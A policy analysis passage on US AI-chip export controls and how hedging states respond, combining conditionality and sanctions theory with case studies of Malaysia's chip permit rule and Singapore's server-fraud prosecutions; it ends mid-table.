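The EU could offer an unusually large reward: membership. Between 2004 and 2007 it admitted twelve countries, ten of them formerly communist, which had to adopt its rules before joining. *Governance by Conditionality* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2004) explains the results with an external incentives model. In this model, the EU offers a reward for meeting its conditions, and a government complies if it expects to gain more from the reward than it would lose by meeting them. If the government refuses, the EU normally withholds the reward and does nothing more.

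In this model, states comply more when the reward is larger or comes sooner. They comply more for membership than for a looser association, and more for a reward due next year than for one due in ten years. Speed should matter at least as much for chips, because a data centre that waits two years for approval may open with outdated equipment.

Governments also need to know what to do. If the conditions are vague, governments delay, do too little or take the wrong measures. The EU reduced this problem with detailed requirements and regular progress reports. The November rule gives the five listed countries no comparable instructions for getting off the list.

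For outside pressure to be credible, a government has to believe that it will lose the reward if it refuses and receive it if it complies. An outside power that needs little from the target can easily withhold the reward, which makes its threat believable, but it also has little to lose by breaking its promise, which makes the promise less believable. Washington is in this position with most hedging states, and it has changed its terms three times since January 2025. Once the outside power has invested in preparing the target, its promise becomes more believable and its threat less so. American companies with expensive data centres in Malaysia, for example, would be among the first to object if Washington cut the country off.

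The last factor is the domestic cost of complying. A government may fear losing an election, face opposition from groups that can block the measure, or lack the staff to apply it. But it may welcome an outside demand as political cover for something it already wanted to do. *The External Incentives Model Embedded*, a study of five of the EU's eastern neighbours, separates the costs of domestic transformation from regulatory costs. Chip rules mostly impose regulatory costs, such as customer checks and staff to handle licensing.

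*The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2017) examines whether the model still worked in less favourable conditions. The EU offered the western Balkans and Turkey the same reward as before and could refuse it just as easily, but its promise had become less believable. Turkey carried out major reforms after it became an official candidate in 1999, but they lost momentum after 2005, as opposition inside the EU made Turkish membership look unlikely. Macedonia passed many laws to align with EU rules, then slowed down after Greece blocked the start of membership negotiations because of a dispute over the country's name.

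Smaller rewards could still work if they were certain and would come soon. Croatia cooperated with the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia when the EU made the start of membership talks depend on the arrest of General Ante Gotovina. States in the western Balkans also complied quickly in return for visa-free travel.

The new members' later conduct fits the model less well. The EU could no longer withhold membership once they had joined, so under the model their compliance should have declined. Compliance did decline on democratic standards in Hungary and Poland, where any serious penalty needed the agreement of every other member government. But most new members followed the EU's single market rules better than most old ones, judging by the formal warnings the European Commission issued between 2008 and 2015. The EU could take members to court over those rules, though the penalties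 were much smaller than exclusion. Countries that had built competent offices for applying EU law before joining also complied better afterwards. A reward may therefore leave behind working institutions even after it can no longer be withheld.

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier concluded that credibility mattered most. But many of the existing studies they drew on share the model's assumptions, and several of the failures have more than one plausible cause. In the published version, *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2019), they acknowledged that the model's conditions are highly abstract and that it assumes generally favourable circumstances. Circumstances are less favourable for chips, because the candidates wanted to join the EU and had no comparable offer from anyone else, whereas a hedging state wants to avoid joining either side.

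### Persuasion and the fear of further demands

American officials also try to persuade other states by holding summits, drafting joint declarations and inviting partners into working groups. *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (Kelley, 2004) compared persuasion with incentives in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania during the 1990s. All three European organisations in the study wanted these countries to change their laws on ethnic minorities. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) relied on visits, letters and advice. The EU and the Council of Europe used these methods too, but could also make admission depend on a change in the law.

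Kelley used statistics, case studies and counterfactual analysis to separate the effects of persuasion and membership incentives. Persuasion without an incentive rarely changed policy. When it did, domestic opposition was usually weak and the change moderate. Membership incentives worked even against strong opposition, partly because politicians did not have to be convinced. One Estonian member of parliament told Kelley that she had changed her vote on citizenship for stateless children because of the link to EU membership. Persuasion still had an effect, because advice from the OSCE and the Council of Europe often determined what the new laws contained.

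Kelley measured changes in law and policy, so the findings apply most directly to the adoption of chip rules. They suggest that American advice could influence how a government writes a permit system, but that a government facing serious opposition would need a concrete reward to introduce one. Kelley also warns against generalising about incentives. Research on the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had found no statistically significant link between their loan conditions and the reforms that borrowers adopted.

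In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that giving in to economic pressure can also hurt a government in later disputes. Besides losing what it concedes, the government may weaken its position or gain a reputation for giving in. These losses matter more when it expects more conflict with the country applying the pressure. Drezner therefore expected adversaries to concede less than allies under the same pressure. The paradox is that governments are most willing to sanction adversaries, against whom sanctions achieve least. His main evidence included Russia's economic pressure on other former Soviet republics in the 1990s.

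Hedging states are neither allies nor adversaries of the United States, so their expectations of Washington can change. A government may accept a permit rule if it expects no further demands. It has more reason to refuse if it expects Washington to ask next for a ban on Huawei equipment, and then for limits on Chinese investment. Each new American demand, even one unrelated to chips, makes it more reasonable to fear that others will follow. Beijing may also learn from the concession that pressure works.

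### When compliance pays

A single inequality can combine most of these ideas. It is this reference's own simplification, and none of the scholars above uses it. A state complies when

(p_c − p_n) × V > C + L

V is the value of access to American chips, compared with the best alternative. The chance of getting that access is p_c if the state complies and p_n if it doesn't. C is what the state loses at home by complying, and L is what it loses in Chinese business or goodwill.

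The inequality comes from comparing the expected results of complying and refusing. A state that complies can expect p_c × V − (C + L), while a state that refuses can expect p_n × V. The benefit of complying therefore depends on how much it raises the chance of access. A state that is sure to receive chips anyway has no reason to make concessions for them, even if it needs them badly.

The numbers here and below are invented. Suppose access is worth 100 to the state and complying brings total losses of 40. If complying raises the chance of access from 0.3 to 0.9, the expected gain is 60, and the state should comply. If the state doubts Washington's promise and puts its chance after complying at only 0.6, the expected gain is 30, and it should refuse. The chips, the losses and the threat are the same in both cases.

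The exclusion for US-headquartered companies weakens the incentive from the other side, by raising p_n. Whatever the host government does, local customers can rent the chips that American cloud companies bring in without a licence. This is not a complete substitute, since a government may also want local companies to own data centres. Suppose that, of the total value of 100, 60 comes from using the computing power and 40 from owning it. The exclusion raises the chance of use without compliance to 0.8, while the chance of ownership stays at 0.3. The overall chance is then

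p_n = (60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.3) ÷ 100 = 0.6

Compliance now adds only 0.3 to the chance of access, even if Washington's promise is reliable, and the gain of 30 is no longer enough to justify complying. A government that cares more about ownership would still comply. If ownership accounts for 80 of the 100, p_n is 0.4 and the gain from complying is 50. The current rule therefore gives governments that want their own data centres the strongest incentive to comply. A state worried about depending on American companies would also want its own data centres.

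The table adds two cases. In one, better Chinese chips reduce the extra value of American ones from 100 to 60. In the other, the state expects concessions to bring further demands, as in Drezner's argument, and counts this as an additional loss of 25.

| Case | p_c | p_n | V | Expected gain from complying | Cost of complying | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible promise | 0.9 | 0.3 | 100 | 60 | 40 | Yes |
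| Doubtful promise | 0.6 | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 40 | No |
| Ready access through American companies | 0.9 | 0.6 | 100 | 30 | 40 | No |
| Better Chinese chips | 0.9 | 0.3 | 60 | 36 | 40 | No |
| Fear of further demands | 0.9 | 0.3 | 100 | 60 | 65 | No |

The inequality leaves out penalties unrelated to chips, such as the import restrictions that Washington has threatened. A government could comply to protect its exports even if access to chips would not be reason enough. If a state passes a chip rule during tariff negotiations, the rule alone is therefore poor evidence that it did so to gain access to chips.

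It also treats the state as one decision-maker who must choose now. In practice, an industry ministry may get the benefit while data-centre operators bear the cost. A government can also wait, and the value Tran sees in delay might outweigh a small gain from complying now.

### Chip access as the reward for joining an agreement

Several researchers have proposed using access to chips to bring states into an international agreement on AI safety. They want governments to oversee the most powerful AI systems, whereas American export controls are mainly meant to keep computing power from China. But both approaches use chip access as an incentive and face many of the same difficulties.

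In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than individual companies, based on whether their regulation met international standards. Participating states would refuse imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. They suggested that participating states could be required to apply both restrictions to keep their own certification, which would give each state its own reason to exclude uncertified countries.

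*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a system modeled on nuclear treaties. An international agency would monitor how states regulate frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable models. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only states with a certified system could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would begin with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity, then add records of each transfer and random audits, and later add security features to the chips themselves.

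Belfield's argument relies on the supply of AI chips being concentrated. Each sensitive good that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. This keeps p_n in the inequality low, because an excluded state has few other suppliers. But an import ban doesn't stop a state's companies from renting chips abroad, so the agreement would also have to cover remote access. Otherwise p_n would rise much as it does under the American exclusion.

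If one country controls the supply of chips, it can also withhold them from a state that has met every condition. The nuclear comparison can obscure this disadvantage of concentration. The promise of chips would be more believable if an international agency decided who had complied and the supplier had committed to accepting its decision. Neither proposal can work as a reward without some such commitment from Washington. The Diffusion Rule, which also tied extra chips to commitments by governments, left the decision with American officials.

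The value of the reward also depends on how AI develops. Belfield assumes that greater computing power will keep driving progress, and accepts that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the case. If a country can build a useful model with fewer chips, losing access to large numbers of them harms it less. Most hedging states are not trying to train frontier models. They want chips for cloud services and for running models that others have trained, so the reward would be most persuasive if it also covered ordinary data centres.

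The domestic burden of an agreement depends heavily on where it sets its threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations. Trager and colleagues suggested 10²⁴. A cluster of 760 H100s running at the usual 40 percent of peak speed could perform 10²¹ operations in about an hour and 10²⁴ in under six weeks, but would need more than a year for 10²⁵. A state with no frontier developers would therefore have almost nothing to regulate at the highest threshold, but would have to monitor many ordinary customers at the lowest.

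A safety agreement could harm a hedging state's relations with China less than American export controls do. If China joined the agreement, or could join on the same terms as everyone else, other members would not have to turn away customers merely for being Chinese, and L might fall close to zero. However, Belfield would build the Secure Chips Agreement on the existing American controls. If those controls continued to exclude China, a hedging state that joined would lose some of its Chinese business.

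### What to expect from hedging states

The theories lead to different expectations for adopting a rule, enforcing it, joining a coalition and diversifying. Adoption should be the easiest for Washington to obtain, because a government can pass a rule quickly, American officials can see it, and the wording can leave room for existing Chinese customers. States should adopt rules when a decision on licences or tariffs is near and Washington has made clear what it wants. If they adopt rules when they expect no reward or penalty, that would count against the incentives explanation and make domestic interests or persuasion more likely causes.

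Enforcement is likely to lag behind rule-making. Suppose a government values access to chips at 100, the burden of passing a rule at 10, and the added burden of enforcing it at 30. Passing the rule raises the chance of access from 0.3 to 0.8, because the rule is most of what Washington can observe. Enforcement raises it only from 0.8 to 0.9. The rule therefore brings a gain of 50 for a burden of 10, while enforcement adds a gain of 10 for a burden of 30, so the government passes the rule and does little to enforce it. Enforcement becomes more likely if American investigators share evidence that lets both governments see what is happening, or if local companies would lose valuable American business after a scandal. The European record suggests that states with capable agencies will keep enforcing when outside attention fades. Prosecutors may also have their own reasons to act, since smuggling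 usually involves fraud or false customs declarations.

Access to chips should have little effect on whether states join the coalition as long as members get only slightly better access than non-members. Signing the non-binding Pax Silica Declaration causes a government little trouble at home, though Beijing can see the signature and may object. Signing does not remove the licence requirement, so p_c in the inequality is only slightly higher than p_n. The states that join should mostly be those with many ties to the United States or other reasons to want a place in the coalition, such as investment or influence over its plans. A wave of new members after November 2026 would be evidence against this expectation if they had few such ties and received no better access.

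Diversification should increase when governments doubt that Washington will keep its promises, both among states that comply and among those that refuse. An alternative supplier protects a compliant state if the terms change again. Domestic or Chinese chips also reduce V over time, so pressure that produces a new rule this year can leave Washington with less leverage in five years. If reliable access draws hedging states closer, those that receive it should start spending less on alternatives. Continued spending would be harder to interpret, because a government might want its own chip industry for the jobs.

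## Malaysia's permit rule for AI chips

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring companies to get a permit before sending American AI chips out of the country. Less than two weeks earlier, newspapers had reported that the United States was preparing to restrict chip sales to Malaysia, and the two governments were negotiating tariffs at the time. The United States did not impose the restrictions that year, but in November 2026 it included Malaysia among the five countries where companies need licences. Malaysia's case therefore shows how a hedging state adopts a chip rule under pressure and what it does when the rule fails to protect it.

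### Pressure before the rule

A fraud case in Singapore in February 2025 drew attention to Malaysia because the servers involved had gone there from Singapore. In March, Malaysia's then trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that Washington had asked Malaysia to track every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. American officials wanted to be sure that servers reached their intended data centres and were not then shipped elsewhere.

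AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026) reports that Malaysian police opened an investigation in April into American allegations that proxy companies in Malaysia were obtaining chips illicitly or passing them through the country. The United States had complained to the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI), which runs Malaysia's export controls.

After the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May, Washington had little to withhold from Malaysia unless it threatened new controls. That month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a system built on Huawei's AI chips, then withdrew the remarks.

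The law firm Baker Botts describes another incident that worried Washington. Engineers from a Chinese company reportedly brought 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia to develop AI models on American chips there and take the results home, which did not require moving any chips out of the country.

By early July the administration was drafting controls on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, according to reports that Baker Botts cites. The firm links the scrutiny to a surge in chip shipments and heavy investment in data centres in both countries. On 7 July President Trump also announced a 25 percent tariff on Malaysian goods, to start on 1 August. MITI published its permit rule a week later.

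### How the permit works

MITI used an existing law, the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which is meant to keep sensitive goods from people building weapons of mass destruction. The Act works mainly through a Strategic Items List, which includes military equipment, nuclear materials and navigation systems. Exporters of listed goods need a permit regardless of what they know about how the buyer plans to use them.

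Section 12 of the Act is a catch-all for unlisted goods. It applies when an exporter knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the goods may serve a "restricted activity". According to Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a guide by a Malaysian law firm, the legal definition covers any activity that supports the development, production, use, storage or spread of weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems. It also covers doing business with people engaged in such work.

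On 14 July 2025 the Strategic Trade Controller, the official who administers the Act, issued Directive No. 1/2025, which applied section 12 to advanced AI chips. The rule could take effect the same day because the government did not need a new law.

An annex to the directive defines the chips by their performance. It also covers computers and components that contain them, and some information-security equipment. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the main Malaysian category, 3U090, mirrors the American category for AI chips, 3A090, so Malaysia also measures chips by TPP. A chip below 4,800 TPP falls outside the category if its maker did not design or market it for data centres. The category covers the H100, which is well above that threshold.

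A company that has to give notice before exporting H100 servers from Malaysia emails an assessment form to MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before shipping. The secretariat decides whether the shipment may go ahead and whether it needs a permit. According to Baker McKenzie, a permit application must include the manufacturer's export classification of the chips and a re-export licence from the country they came from.

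Requiring a re-export licence ties Malaysia's decision to Washington's. If BIS refuses a licence for a buyer in Shanghai, the company can't complete its Malaysian application, and shipping the servers anyway could break both Malaysian and American law. It is less clear what the company would have attached to an application for a buyer in Jakarta, since most such sales needed no American licence until November 2026.

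According to Rahmat Lim, a person who knowingly breaks section 12 faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to RM10 million (about US$2.4 million), and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. These maximums are halved for anyone who acts without intent or knowledge. An eight-chip H100 server has sold for around US$300,000, so the largest corporate fine would buy about sixteen. Prison is therefore the more serious deterrent for anyone moving hundreds of servers.

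### Every export, or only suspicious ones

MITI announced a broader rule than the directive appears to contain. *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) requires a permit for all exports of these chips and all shipments of them through Malaysia to other countries. But it cites section 12 as its authority, and whether section 12 applies depends on what the exporter knows or suspects.

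The law firm Rahmat Lim concluded that, on a plain reading of the rule, an exporter with no reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction does not have to notify anyone. The firm left open whether MITI would require notice for every shipment.

This matters most for ordinary commercial sales. Suppose a reseller in Johor sells H100s to a Chinese internet company that wants to train a shopping assistant. American controls aim to stop sales like this, but the buyer has no obvious connection to weapons. Under MITI's account, the reseller needs a permit. If the lawyers are right, the reseller can ship the chips without telling MITI, although the sale still breaks American law. Baker McKenzie thought it was unclear how closely MITI would examine sales to Chinese technology companies.

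MITI has kept to its broad version of the rule, repeating on 13 November 2026 that companies must obtain a permit before exporting high-performance American AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Most established exporters will probably comply, because they need the ministry's approval for other goods too. But a court would apply the Act itself, and a reseller on trial over a commercial sale could argue that section 12 did not cover it. Prosecutors may therefore prefer the Customs Act 1967, which makes it a serious offence to give customs officers false information about such goods, whether or not there is a link to weapons.

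MITI's announcement referred only to chips of US origin, but both law firms found that the directive is not limited by country of origin. As written, it could apply to a Huawei chip leaving Malaysia.

MITI could remove the uncertainty about suspicion by adding AI chips to the Strategic Items List. In July 2025 it said the permit was a way to close gaps while it reviewed whether to add them. In a November 2026 statement, MITI still relied on the July 2025 requirement and mentioned no new listing, which suggests it had not yet added the chips. Some chips may have needed a permit even before July 2025, since Baker McKenzie advised exporters to check whether theirs already met the specifications on the list.

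### Imports, customers and rented chips

The rule applies only to chips leaving Malaysia or passing through it. A company needs no permit or licence to import them. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Malaysian regulations also do not require data centres to disclose their end users. A data centre can rent chips to a Chinese company without notifying MITI under the directive, because the chips stay in Malaysia.

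The table compares these rules with the American ones, assuming that the companies in Malaysia do not have their headquarters in the United States.

| Activity | MITI's announcement | The directive as lawyers read it | US rules since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import H100s for a data centre in Johor | No permit | No notice | Licence |
| Export H100s to a Chinese company with no known weapons link | Permit | No notice | Licence |
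| Export H100s to a suspected weapons programme | Permit | 30 days' notice, then a permit if MITI approves | Licence |
| Rent 1,000 H100s in Johor to a Chinese AI company | No permit | No notice | Licence, because the total exceeds 12 million TPP |
| Take on a tenant without checking who owns it | No rule | No rule | BIS expects the data centre to check |

For Malaysia, the rental business matters more than re-exports. Teoh cites industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, or around 700 megawatts, serves the Chinese market. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 95 servers that reach the American threshold draw just under one megawatt. Many of the machines serving Chinese customers are probably ordinary servers, or run the recommender systems that BIS exempts. But if a tenth of the 700 megawatts went to other AI work, it would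 power about 70 times the threshold number of servers.

Nvidia requires more customer screening from its Malaysian partners than the Malaysian government does. Its cloud partners must provide some information about their customers and limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. A large partner could stay within that limit and still exceed the American threshold many times over.

The government had good reason to leave rentals alone. Teoh reports that it approved RM95.8 billion (about US$23 billion) of data-centre investment in the first half of 2026, or 43.9 percent of all approved investment. In 2021 the figure was RM1.25 billion, or 0.4 percent. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, puts data-centre and cloud investment for the first nine months of 2026 at RM123.5 billion. If the two figures for 2026 count the same kinds of project, investment fell to about RM28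 billion in the third quarter, from an average of RM48 billion in each of the first two. The slowdown would then predate the November rule, although a few large approvals can easily change a quarterly total.

A limit on renting to Chinese customers would have threatened part of this investment. The export permit had almost no effect on genuine data centres, because they had bought their chips to use in Malaysia.

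### Sixteen months of enforcement

MITI's statement of November 2026 did not say how many permits had been issued or refused, and the ministers quoted in newspapers on chip diversion that month mentioned no prosecution under the directive. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of how the rule is working. Even if MITI published the number of permits, a low figure would be hard to interpret. It could mean that few chips were leaving Malaysia, that exporters had adopted the lawyers' narrow reading, or that smugglers were ignoring the system.

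The police investigation is the clearest sign of activity. MITI leads the work under the Strategic Trade Act, and the central bank, the tax authority, the communications regulator and customs are also involved, according to AsiaOne. The police began investigating three months before the permit rule existed, so the rule did not prompt the investigation. In November 2026, nineteen months into the investigation, Home Minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail called such inquiries highly complex and did not say whether the police had found evidence to support the American allegations.

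Saifuddin was speaking during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that Washington suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, had brought its own servers and chips into Malaysia and rented space in data centres there. On 10 November Johari Abdul Ghani, who had succeeded Zafrul as trade minister, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because Malaysia had no credible evidence and no formal request from a foreign authority. Three days later MITI denied that it had ever cleared the company and said it was working with customs to check whether any of the chips had left the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that they had.

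These statements could all be true if the police were investigating diversion in general rather than Speedmatrix. Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, in what MITI called routine monitoring. Yet the ministry seems not to have started checking for re-exports by the company until the affair was in the news. Export permits can't reveal a missing chip unless someone also records the chips that come in and later checks that they are still there.

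### Malaysia's response to the November 2026 rule

AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that Johari responded to the American rule on 18 November by telling data-centre operators to comply. He was also asking American officials to explain the licensing requirements and how the rule applied to services for third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that MITI would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements once Washington officially communicated them. Some of these projects were already operating and others under construction.

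Operators could not safely wait for that notice, because the rule took effect the next day. Data centres already serving Chinese companies on a large scale must meet its February deadline whether or not MITI has written to them.

On 19 November the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, announced a review of whether chips brought into or through Malaysia had been re-exported and whether the shipments had complied with Malaysian law. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that local authorities will carry out the review. Six days before the announcement, MITI had said that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies to take them into account.

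The government went further after Washington put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List. On 24 November, Tan (2026) reported in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* that the government was preparing an advisory to operators. Goh (2026), in *US AI chip blacklist*, described Malaysia as urging operators to cut ties with the seven firms. By 1 December, the government had ordered operators not to host the firms, lease capacity to them or do business with them, according to *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026). None of these accounts identifies a Malaysian law that would make the order binding. Most operators would have had reason to comply anyway, because dealing with a blacklisted firm could endanger their own chip supply.

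Johari acknowledged in parliament on 1 December that import records were missing. He asked how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and said Malaysia had proposed that the United States provide a list. The News International adds that the list would let Malaysia track shipments in a public registry and verify that the chips had not moved on to restricted markets.

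The United States should be able to supply much of this information from licence applications and sellers' reports of exempt sales, but it may hesitate to share companies' confidential records, especially for a public registry. Malaysia could also collect chip holders' names itself by requiring an import permit or making data centres register their chips. Either measure would show officials who held the chips before any went missing, but it would also make Malaysia responsible for what it found.

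Anwar has tried to separate companies' duties from state policy. In an interview published on 24 November, he said Malaysia would respect a condition barring an American company from exporting to China, because the company had agreed to it, but would also keep working with Chinese investors and companies (The Straits Times, *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties*, 2026). Under this approach, the government can let American rules bind private companies in Malaysia without adopting those rules as its own.

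The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Anwar told parliament on 1 December he was prepared to accept a condition that American companies export the chips they produce in Malaysia only to the United States. He rejected any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The American rule from November contains neither condition, so Anwar may have been describing other demands in the negotiations, or the rule loosely. The headline is therefore weak evidence that Malaysia will limit what data centres rent to Chinese customers. Ariffin's *US chip curbs* (2026) reported on the same day that Malaysia wanted further clarification before implementing controls.

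Banks moved faster than the government. By 13 November, before BIS announced the rule, lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for upcoming data-centre projects, banking executives told Teoh. The executives expected delays of up to six months while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. That same week, YTL Power, whose parent group is an Nvidia cloud partner, lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, as investors tried to gauge its exposure to Megaspeed. One investment banker said no bank would lend to a company once the United States had begun investigating it. Washington can therefore pressure Malaysian operators through their banks without the Malaysian government's help.

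### Did the pressure work?

The timing and terms of the permit rule suggest that American pressure produced it. Washington had asked Malaysia to track shipments, and MITI acted within two weeks of the reports about draft controls. The directive uses the American performance thresholds, and permit applications depend on a foreign re-export licence. MITI's announcement also urged companies to meet their international obligations to avoid secondary sanctions, the penalties a country imposes on foreigners for dealing with its targets.

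Both the draft chip controls and the 25 percent tariff due to start on 1 August gave Malaysia a reason to act in July, and the tariff would have affected far more of the economy. Malaysia may also have wanted to protect its reputation with investors after the Singapore case. The public record does not show how officials weighed these reasons.

The rule's design supports a less flattering account, in which Malaysia did the least that might avert American controls. MITI used an existing law and did not regulate the rental business, so the permit would not have stopped the Chinese engineers who came with 80 terabytes of data. To prevent diversion, MITI would at least have needed to know who was importing chips, and sixteen months later Malaysia's trade minister said that the ministry did not know.

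Malaysia had little time in July 2025, and section 12 was a quick way to act, but that does not explain why the chips were apparently still not on the Strategic Items List in late 2026. Malaysia can hardly be faulted for leaving rentals unrestricted. Washington had asked about shipments, and American law generally allowed data centres to rent chips to Chinese customers. The United States itself did not restrict these rentals until November 2026. However, its tolerance of rentals does not explain why Malaysia lacked the import records it needed to track shipments at all.

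The two accounts are compatible. A government can adopt a rule under pressure and still look for the least burdensome version of it, as the incentives model would suggest. The Malaysian case is good evidence that Washington can get a rule adopted, but it gives little sign that adoption led to enforcement. More activity followed the scandal and the new American rule in November 2026 than the permit had visibly produced.

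It is also uncertain whether the rule helped Malaysia. Baker Botts thought the permit strengthened Malaysia's position as a trusted hub, and the draft controls did not take effect in 2025. But the Trump administration was then starting to promote exports of American AI, so it might have dropped the draft without any concession from Malaysia.

### Compliance after the listing

The November listing may weaken Malaysia's reasons to comply further, because its companies still need licences even though it adopted a permit rule. The effect depends on why Malaysian officials think the US listed their country.

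Suppose that in July 2025 they considered it equally likely that Washington would take Malaysia's conduct into account and that it would ignore it. They expected a 0.2 chance of being on a future list if conduct counted, and a 0.7 chance if it didn't. (These numbers are invented.) After the listing, the probability that conduct counts falls from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.22

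Officials who think this way have much less reason to make another concession. But they might accept that their enforcement was weak, and that a Washington which cared about conduct would probably have listed them for it. If they put that chance at 0.6 instead of 0.2, the result is

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46

The listing then hardly affects their belief that better conduct would be rewarded, and it gives them a reason to enforce the rule properly. BIS could encourage this interpretation by explaining what Malaysia failed to do and what would get it off the list. Singapore's listing is evidence against this interpretation, since Singapore had already prosecuted suspects and joined Pax Silica.

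The listing also makes some further steps easier. In 2025, a Malaysian rule requiring data centres to identify their customers would have imposed a new burden and driven some Chinese tenants away. Since November 2026, operators have already had to check who owns their customers to comply with American law. Malaysia could now require them to give the same information to MITI at little extra expense. The remaining drawback is mostly diplomatic, because Beijing might object more to a Malaysian law than to private companies obeying an American one.

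Some incentives to cooperate remain even if Malaysia stays on the list. BIS decides on each licence separately, so help from the Malaysian government could improve a local company's chances. Washington has also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion, and Anwar puts Malaysia's exports to the United States at RM100 billion. These incentives encourage visible cooperation, such as reviewing past shipments and warning operators about blacklisted firms. They give Malaysia less reason to restrict lawful rentals to Chinese customers, unless Washington treats allowing those rentals as tolerating evasion.

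Malaysia also has reason for the fear Drezner describes, that further demands will follow. American lawmakers are trying to include several export-control measures in the annual defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

Malaysia was still negotiating on 6 December, when Anwar said he had told Johari and the second finance minister to ask chip manufacturers how the restrictions would affect them. He said tens of thousands of jobs were at stake. He had discussed the matter with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and hoped to raise it with Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he thought a common position in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) would strengthen its members' arguments.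 Four of the five countries on the American list belong to ASEAN, but a common position would be hard to keep if Washington offered one of them better terms for enforcing the restrictions more strictly than its neighbours.

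## Enforcement and shared information in Singapore

Singapore took almost the opposite course from Malaysia, relying on ordinary criminal law instead of writing a permit rule for AI chips. By mid-November 2026, its prosecutors had charged five people and six companies over servers that may have contained such chips. Singapore had also joined Pax Silica, but the United States still put it on the same list as Malaysia.

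### Domestic law and foreign controls

Singapore controls exports of military equipment and sensitive civilian goods under its Strategic Goods (Control) Act. The Act's lists largely follow those that supplier countries agree on in groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and dual-use technology. Singapore also applies UN Security Council sanctions. The United States set its thresholds for AI chips on its own, not through these groups or the UN.

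Singapore does not enforce such unilateral controls, but it expects companies operating there to take them into account. It does not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to get round another country's controls through fraud or dishonesty. The Ministry of Home Affairs set out this policy in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), a statement of 12 November.

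K Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs, had taken the same position in March 2025 and said it applied to all of Singapore's trading partners. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), he also described joint sessions at which Singaporean and American agencies explain to local companies how US export controls may affect them.

This position suits a hedging state because Singapore can help American investigators without accepting that American rules bind it. It could help Beijing in the same way if a company in Singapore lied to evade Chinese controls on rare earths. But a company that breaks American law without deceiving anyone may commit no offence in Singapore.

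### The server fraud case

The prosecutions began with an anonymous tip-off, which Shanmugam said did not come from any government. On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three men the next day. The Singapore Police Force said in *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025) that 22 individuals and companies were under investigation.

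Two weeks later, prosecutors told a court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). That would buy about 1,300 eight-chip H100 servers at around US$300,000 each. This is just a guide to scale, because Shanmugam said only that the servers might contain Nvidia chips.

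Prosecutors charged a fourth person in April 2026 and charged companies for the first time in July. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) sets out the allegations against three officers of the Aperia Group, which consists of related Singapore companies, and against the man who controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life. On 13 November prosecutors charged two firms that had bought servers from Aperia, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case*.

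| Defendants | What prosecutors allege | Law |
|---|---|---|
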